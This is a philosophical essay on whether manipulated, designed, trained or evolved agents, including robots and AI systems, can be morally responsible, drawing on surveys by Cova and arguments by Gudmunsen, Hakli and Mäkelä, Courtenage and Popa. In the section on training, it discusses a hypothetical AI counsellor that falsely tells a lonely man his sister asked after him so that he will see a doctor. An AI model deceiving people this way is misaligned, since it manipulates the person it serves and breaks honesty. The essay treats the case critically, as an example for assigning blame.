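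Björnsson's hypothesis comes closer to Gudmunsen's threshold than the other psychological proposals do, since both concern how much someone explains. But the hypothesis applies to one act at a time, and what people find significant depends on their interests. Bill's cellmate may explain the murder by Bill's hatred, while a journalist investigating Dr Z explains it by the indoctrination. The hypothesis could also account for Fischer's stalemate over Ernie. Readers have Diana's plan in mind when they reach the theft only if they start with her rather than with John and Mary.

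If this is how we judge, that is a reason not to use our sense of what explains an act as a test of autonomy, because whether Bill governs himself can't depend on whether we ask his cellmate or the journalist.

### The goddess and the wallet

Dr Z and the tourist both interfere with someone who already exists. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested stories based on Mele's zygote argument, in which the designer acts before the agent has any values to override.

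In his first study, a goddess creates a zygote knowing for certain that it will become a man, again called Bill, who will kill his aunt at thirty for her money. In the second version, she foresees only a 95% chance of the murder. In the third, she has nothing to do with Bill's conception. After exclusions, 532 people rated Bill's responsibility, blame and desert on a scale from −3 to 3. The averages were 1.90, 2.23 and 2.73, so the goddess's involvement lowered the ratings, but 86% of those who read the first version still gave Bill a score above zero.

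Other participants read that Bill gave his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. Whether the goddess had designed him made no significant difference to how responsible he seemed. Cova had predicted this from a modified version of Sripada's theory. People tend to believe that others are good deep down, so they find it easier to accept that a designed man's generosity is his own than that his greed is. The theory doesn't fit the results perfectly, because participants thought the designed benefactor's deep self played less of a part but held him just as responsible.

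In a second study, with 1,111 people, Cova replaced the murder with a case in which Bill either keeps or returns a wallet containing $500. The goddess made no significant difference. Cova then collected 255 more answers about a version of Bill who lives in a world without goddesses. This version scored 1.25 for keeping the money, compared with 0.85 for the Bill whom a goddess had created to keep it.

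Cova thinks these results support both a hard-line and a soft-line reply to Mele. Most people hold the designed man responsible, which undermines the first premise of Mele's argument. Those who hold him less responsible may do so because they see a difference between him and ordinary people, since participants were more inclined to say that his own decisions and wants played no part.

Mele doubts that untrained people's views on theoretical questions about free will are worth much, and would rather ask people who have thought long and hard about free will and remain undecided. Cova replies that responsibility is not a technical notion that only philosophers understand, and that he is an expert himself and has never thought Ernie unfree. He adds that Mele expects some of these undecided experts to excuse a designed murderer more readily than a designed donor, as Cova's untrained participants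 did.

### Probability and the share of a life

Cova's studies varied how likely the act was. Reducing the goddess's certainty to 95% in the murder case did not significantly change the combined score, but it did raise answers to the blame question from 1.74 to 2.28. Reducing it to 67% in the case of keeping the wallet changed the combined score only from 0.85 to 0.99, which could easily be chance.

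Probability may still make a difference. By a rough calculation from Cova's figures, the true increase in the wallet case could be anywhere from zero to almost half a point. The goddess's involvement lowered Bill's score by only 0.40 in total, so the study could have missed an effect as large as that whole reduction. The percentages also show how well the goddess can predict Bill, not how much she changed him.

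None of these researchers varied how much of a person's behaviour the designer explains. They asked participants about a single act involving a killing, a raid or a wallet, not the rest of the person's life. In one of Cova's wallet stories, the goddess foresees everything Bill will ever do, but the questions are still only about the money.

In such a study, some participants could read that Diana planned a tenth of what Ernie does, and others that she planned nine tenths. All of them would rate how much credit Ernie deserves for helping a neighbour move house, an act Diana did not plan. If people apply a threshold to the whole agent, Ernie should get less credit when Diana planned more of his other acts. If they judge each act separately, her other plans should make no difference.

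The tourist's drug explains one act, while the goddess's zygote contributes to everything Bill does. Yet bypassing lowered the businessman's rating by 1.79 points, and the goddess's intervention lowered the murderous Bill's by 0.83 on a scale of the same length. The stories and questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but these results don't suggest that people excuse someone more when a manipulator explains more of his life.

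### What the ratings measure

An argument that assumes everyone agrees Ernie is not responsible is weakened if most people disagree. Surveys can also act as a check on philosophers, who, as Björnsson notes, have conflicting intuitions about these cases and may favour the ones that suit their theories.

These ratings, however, measure how strongly people agree with a statement, not how much blame they assign, and someone can strongly agree that Bill deserves a little blame. The fall in the businessman's average from 5.42 to 3.63 may mean that everyone blames him somewhat less, or that some people excuse him altogether while others blame him as much as before. The average therefore cannot settle Todd's dispute with Tierney about whether manipulation merely reduces blame.

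Participants may also be judging a different person from the one the philosopher described. In Björnsson's study, 41 people denied that Bill had thought clearly about his desires and values, although the story said he had. According to Björnsson, Gorin's *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013) raised a similar problem for Sripada, pointing out that participants did not think Bill met all the usual compatibilist conditions, whereas Pereboom's cases are meant to be about someone who does.

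None of these studies asked directly about autonomy either. A participant might excuse Bill because she thinks Dr Z lied to him about Mrs White. Her excusing him is no evidence of whether Bill governs himself, because a false belief can excuse someone who is fully self-governing.

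## Robots that are programmed, trained or evolved

Bill, the man the survey participants judged, is fictional, but engineers make real agents. Some philosophers argue that no robot could be responsible for what it does, because engineers gave it its character.

People who doubt that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer when we punish them. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) point out that roboticists can always promise to add the missing feature to the next model. They therefore imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, knows what its actions will lead to, and adopts the values it thinks the best reasons support. They argue that this robot would still not be autonomous.

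They compare the robot's engineers with the dean who altered Beth. Unlike Beth, the robot had no earlier values to override, but they quote a passage in which Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain unsheddable values already in place. Mele thinks we can reasonably call these values compelled, even though the devil bypassed nothing. He says the same of values that someone engineers in an existing agent before it has any control over its mental life.

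A robot that learns may surprise even its makers, but Hakli and Mäkelä think this makes no difference to whether it is responsible for its actions. They argue that a robot with no objective would never do anything, and so would never learn. Engineers therefore have to give it at least one objective, such as a reward function, which scores the robot's actions and which the robot tries to maximise. Because the robot cannot get rid of this objective, which guides everything it learns, Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it is not properly responsible for any action that stems from the objective.

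This sets the threshold very low, because one engineered objective is enough to excuse the robot, even if that objective explains little about why the robot did one thing rather than another.

The same test might also excuse human beings. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question his life, and he eventually becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether we could even imagine such a story about a robot. But something in the mercenary must have made the killing trouble him, perhaps an inborn capacity for pity that he could not shed. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that compulsion need not come from an agent, so they can't reply that his pity doesn't compel him because it came from evolution. The mercenary seems better off than the robot because he had more than one thing to care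 about.

Ernie is another difficulty for them, since Diana made him but no unsheddable value motivates his act. On Mele's account, then, makers threaten an agent's autonomy by giving it values it can't shed, and an engineered value may still be one the agent can shed.

### The Design Hypothesis

Gudmunsen generalises the argument about robots into what he calls the Design Hypothesis, which is that being designed always prevents an agent from meeting the conditions for the autonomy that responsibility requires.

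He thinks the hypothesis covers every possible artificial system, including those that learn. Even a machine that worked exactly like a human being would be designed, since its function would be, roughly, to work like a human being. The threshold that kept the cancer-resistant person from counting as designed cannot do the same for a robot, because the robot's makers gave it its only function. We therefore have to ask how much of the robot's conduct its makers must explain before the robot is excused.

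The standard objection to the hypothesis is that humans didn't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reply in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that an agent can be autonomous even in a deterministic world if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values, but that a robot's choices do not.

Gudmunsen thinks this reply doesn't address Frankfurt and Fischer's question. They are also compatibilists, and they ask why a designed agent's goals are any less its own than the goals a human inherits. To answer them, defenders of the hypothesis need a historical condition that ordinary people meet and robots don't.

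If his condition about causal sources is right, the Design Hypothesis is false, because a designer need not be the causal source of what the agent does. But he thinks designers usually are the causal source. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon would use a heavier material to make up for the weaker gravity, and designers of agents likewise adapt their work to the circumstances. He concludes that no existing artificial system is autonomous, and neither is any that engineers produce by the usual methods of machine learning.

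### Wings, dice and evolution

Engineers might try to escape this result by building a robot whose function is to be autonomous. Gudmunsen compares them to Daedalus giving Icarus wings of wax. The engineers would still have to give the robot parts such as eyes and a brain, and each part would limit what it could do. If the robot couldn't fly or breathe underwater, that would be because of how they designed it, whereas humans can't fly because of how we evolved.

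This objection conflates two kinds of influence that the computer scientist Simon Courtenage separates in a 2023 paper in *AI and Ethics*. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and will step in only if Y is about to do something harmless. Y can still be responsible for stealing from Z, because Y may simply want to steal. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone, Y is not responsible. Building a robot without wings restricts what it can choose, as X does in the first case, but doesn't explain why the robot broke a promise.

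Another suggestion, which Gudmunsen takes from Musiał, is to pick the robot's desires at random. Gudmunsen replies that if the desires are picked from a list the designers wrote, the list is still too strongly linked to what the robot does. If every desire on the list is for some kind of housework, for example, the robot will do housework whichever one is picked. Generating the desires themselves at random would weaken the designers' link to the robot's behaviour, but he suspects that nothing coherent would result.

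Even a coherent random robot would satisfy only those who think other agents are the problem. If chance gave it a single desire that it could never shed, it would be as badly off on Mele's account as the devil's creature.

Adding chance to the robot's decisions seems to help even less. Courtenage compares a machine that picks between two actions at random with a person who throws a die to decide. The person is responsible because she chose to go by the die, whereas the machine's designers chose its random method and instructed it to follow the result.

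Gudmunsen has more hope for evolution and recommends making robots that evolve. Anyone who wants to take over a person's actions has to overcome both the person's reasoning and the desires that evolution gave them, such as hunger or the urge to protect a baby. He calls this a protective effect. Almost all artificial agents lack it because all their motives trace back to their designers.

### Whether choosing the selection process is design

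Engineers already use methods they call evolutionary. Typically they produce many slightly different programs, keep those that do best at some task, vary them at random, and repeat. Gudmunsen thinks agents produced this way probably still lack autonomy. This fits his view that people designed dogs by breeding them. Someone who chooses what counts as success has in effect chosen a function, even if the variations are random.

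Suppose a laboratory puts simple robots in a large hall with too few charging points. Robots that keep running can copy themselves, with small random changes, and nobody scores their behaviour. After many generations, some of them share charging points with their relatives and drive strangers away. The laboratory chose the hall and the number of charging points, and this behaviour would not have evolved without those choices.

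Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the researchers' goals would still explain these robots. Survival and reproduction can be an animal's goals even if it can't represent them. But if artificial creatures reproduced, Popa would explain their offspring and behaviour by the project's overall aims, since scientists might let them breed simply because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

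The designer's purpose explains why there are robots in the hall, but not why one shares its charging point and another doesn't. Similarly, a farmer may keep rabbits for their meat, but that doesn't explain why one rabbit bites another.

Whether the laboratory is the causal source of the sharing depends on what it would have done if sharing had not appeared. If the researchers were only curious to see what would happen, they would have recorded the result and stopped, so their link to the sharing is weak. Their link is much stronger if they wanted robots that share and would have kept removing charging points and starting again until they got them, even if sharing in fact appeared on the first attempt.

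Gudmunsen similarly thinks that even if God were an agent who gave human beings a function by some very remote act, this would not undermine our autonomy. That seems right if God set up the laws of nature and took no further interest. But a god who chose the laws so that a certain treasurer would one day rob his cricket club would be much like Diana.

This creates a problem for his proposal. He wants robots to evolve into moral agents, so he studies how our ancestors became moral, from animals that help each other by instinct, as bees do, to the sympathies of chimpanzees and then human moral concepts. He hopes that designers can recreate some of the conditions that led our ancestors to form such concepts. But designers who keep adjusting the conditions until their robots become moral have a strong link to the robots' morality.

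Gudmunsen could reply that the designers of evolved robots have a strong link only to the robots' general capacity for morality, and not to any particular act. A robot that can recognise a cruel act may still commit one. This is a good reply, but engineers who build the same capacity directly could use it too. If leaving the particular acts to the robot is enough, the robot may not need to evolve. Gudmunsen acknowledges that evolved robots would also face dangers of manipulation, and that their designers would have to be careful.

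### What each reply asks of a designer

The thesis rests on one historical condition that many philosophers reject. In a later paper, *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. He argues that each of several replies to cases like Ernie's can allow for responsible designed agents, but that some constrain the designers much more severely than others.

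We can work out constraints of this kind from the replies to Plum, Ernie and Beth:

| Reply | What the robot's designers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt: only the agent's present state matters | Give it the right capacities and a will it stands behind, by any method |
| Fischer: the agent must have taken responsibility for how it decides | Also let it come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame |
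| Mele: the agent must not act on values it was compelled to have | Make sure that no engineered value it can't shed moves it to act |
| Waller: another agent's successful plan reduces blame | Avoid planning particular acts and bringing them about |
| Gudmunsen in the thesis: no other agent may be the causal source | Leave the causal source of most acts to the robot, evolution or chance |
| Libertarians: the agent's decisions must not be determined | Leave its decisions open, but still under its control |

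Frankfurt's condition is the least demanding, since the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine would meet it as soon as engineers had built it. Fischer's condition takes longer to meet, because the robot probably has to come to believe through its own experience that it can fairly be blamed. Designers could perhaps install that belief, but it would be odd to say that the robot had then taken responsibility for anything.

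The constraints also differ in kind, and a robot can meet one while failing another. Robots that evolved in the hall with a single desire they could never shed might meet the condition in the thesis but fail Mele's. The reverse might be true of a robot if engineers carefully planned its every act but gave it only values that it could later drop.

A sceptic such as Pereboom, who thinks nobody deserves blame for anything, will deny that any robot deserves blame, but will say the same of its engineers.

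### Companies and weak design

In the same 2023 paper, Courtenage compares machines with companies. We blame a company for dumping waste in a river, although nobody thinks the company is conscious. It can weigh its options, pursue aims, and have policies about what counts as harm. A sufficiently intelligent machine could do much the same, so it might seem to deserve blame too.

He thinks it doesn't, because its design works like covert manipulation, in which someone does what she wants but another person has secretly arranged what she wants. People also design companies, but a company has members with wills of their own. If the directors come to care about the river, they can change the company's policies.

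Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They argue that a group gets its purpose and its way of making decisions from its members, and can act only through them. They conclude that the group is subordinate to its members, who are ultimately responsible. In their 2019 paper, they also deny that a robot can be partly responsible as a member of a team with humans, because an agent that isn't fit to be responsible can't share responsibility.

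Courtenage wants to excuse machines but not companies, so he claims that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. This is much too strong as a claim about single acts, since Larry seems to have an excuse for the bank robbery even though the hypnotist left most of him unchanged. It is more plausible as a claim about whether an agent can be responsible in general, but it then sets the threshold for an excuse about as high as it could be. Plum would easily count as an agent who can be responsible, since he sometimes acts on moral reasons that his programmers did not give him. Courtenage, like Hakli and Mäkelä, likens design to manipulation, but he requires the manipulation to be total, while they think a single engineered objective is enough.

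He also thinks that machines can't free themselves by rewriting their own programs, because they would judge every change by the standards of the original design. But a woman who gives up her parents' religion because they brought her up to be honest is also judging by standards they gave her, and we don't usually say they are still manipulating her.

Courtenage concedes that a robot might be free enough to be responsible if its makers gave it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and left it to work out how by learning from people it finds to be happy. This would be a weak design, but he doesn't say where the line between strong and weak design falls, or in what terms we should draw it.

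A goal can be general without being weak. A robot whose goal is to make people happy can choose between telling jokes and baking cakes, but it may be unable to give someone bad news they need to hear. A robot with a weak desire to fold napkins has a much more specific goal, but it can ignore that goal whenever something else matters more. If weak goals are to leave room for responsibility, "weak" should mean that the agent's other concerns can sometimes override them.

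Courtenage's main example comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara, a robot companion to a sick girl, comes to believe that a construction machine is causing the illness, and that she can destroy the machine only by giving up some of the fluid that keeps her working. Courtenage thinks she is not responsible for whatever she does, because her choice is an effect of her design.

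Klara's design presumably explains why she cares so much about the girl, but not her mistaken belief about the machine, and her makers' goal did not require destroying anything. A mother might love her daughter just as helplessly, form the same false belief, and destroy the machine. We would sympathise with her but still think she owed the owners an apology. If Klara has a better excuse, it is probably that she was unable to give the owners' interests any weight.

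### What training changes

Traditional programmers write instructions for what a machine should do in each kind of situation. Developers who train a machine adjust it many times in response to how it behaves, so they may give it a strong tendency to act in some way without ever specifying a particular action.

Popa gives the example of a program that monitors people's mental health and, when it is uncertain, overestimates the risk that they will harm themselves. Overestimating makes sense only because the program's designers want people to seek help. Popa accepts that such systems can set goals of their own, but only as means to the goals that designers gave them through programming and training.

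The counsellor is a hypothetical, far more advanced successor that has every capacity responsibility requires. Its developers train it to get people to seek help, so it errs on the side of caution. One evening it falsely tells a lonely man that his sister has been asking after him, because it has learned that people who hear such things are more likely to see a doctor. Nobody trained it to lie, and its developers would have been horrified.

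Gudmunsen's condition gives different results for the caution and the lie. The developers wanted the caution and would have kept training until they got it, so they may well be its causal source. Their link to the lie is weak, because they would have trained the habit away if they had noticed it. The counsellor's own decision is a better candidate for the source of the lie.

He might object that we can trace every detail of what a designed agent does back to its design. But he doesn't count parents as the causal source of what their children do, so tracing the lie back to the developers is not enough to make them its causal source. They may still deserve blame for careless training, and if Blomberg is right that there is no fixed amount of blame to divide, blaming them need not reduce the counsellor's blame.

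The result is rather harsh on the counsellor, which gets no credit for the caution its developers worked hard to produce but full blame for the lie they overlooked. As with the scientists who programmed Plum, it also matters whether the developers would step in again. If the company went bankrupt and they could no longer do so, the counsellor might start to deserve credit for its caution.

Hakli and Mäkelä would treat the caution and the lie alike, because both come from an objective that the engineers chose. But they assume that a trained machine's objective is its reward function, which need not be true. Developers often use reward scores only during training, to make some kinds of behaviour more likely. The finished machine need not aim for a high score, just as a girl whose parents praised her for practising the cello may come to love the cello and care little about praise.

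The developers may therefore not know what they have made the machine want. This doesn't settle whether the machine is autonomous, since it may be unable to shed a desire that nobody intended, but we do have to look at the desires it actually ended up with. If the counsellor also came to care about honesty, it has less of an excuse for the lie, just as Hob has less of an excuse for the theft once it dislikes cheating people.

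In an earlier chapter of his thesis, Gudmunsen gives a separate reason to doubt that trained machines are autonomous. He suggests that a machine whose supervisors reward and correct it defers to them about morality, because it takes something to be a moral reason solely on the basis of their feedback. Deferring, in this sense, means believing what someone tells you regardless of your other evidence. Some philosophers think that a person who defers about morality is not acting on her own values.

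The counsellor may defer to its developers early in its training, as a small child defers to her father when she thinks hitting is wrong because he says so. But how someone learned a moral view doesn't settle whether she still defers. At fifteen, the girl may tell her father that he was wrong to hit her brother. If the counsellor could likewise object when its developers told it to frighten people for profit, it would no longer be deferring to them, even though it learned from them to care about the people it counsels.

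Gudmunsen is less sure about systems such as large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. He says they might defer to the people who wrote it, but calls this a borderline case. Under his later condition about causal sources, the writers aren't obviously a threat. They are agents, but someone who wrote a letter forgiving her brother has almost no link to what a machine says to a lonely man many years later. The developers who chose the writing have a stronger link, but mostly to the kinds of behaviour they were looking for.
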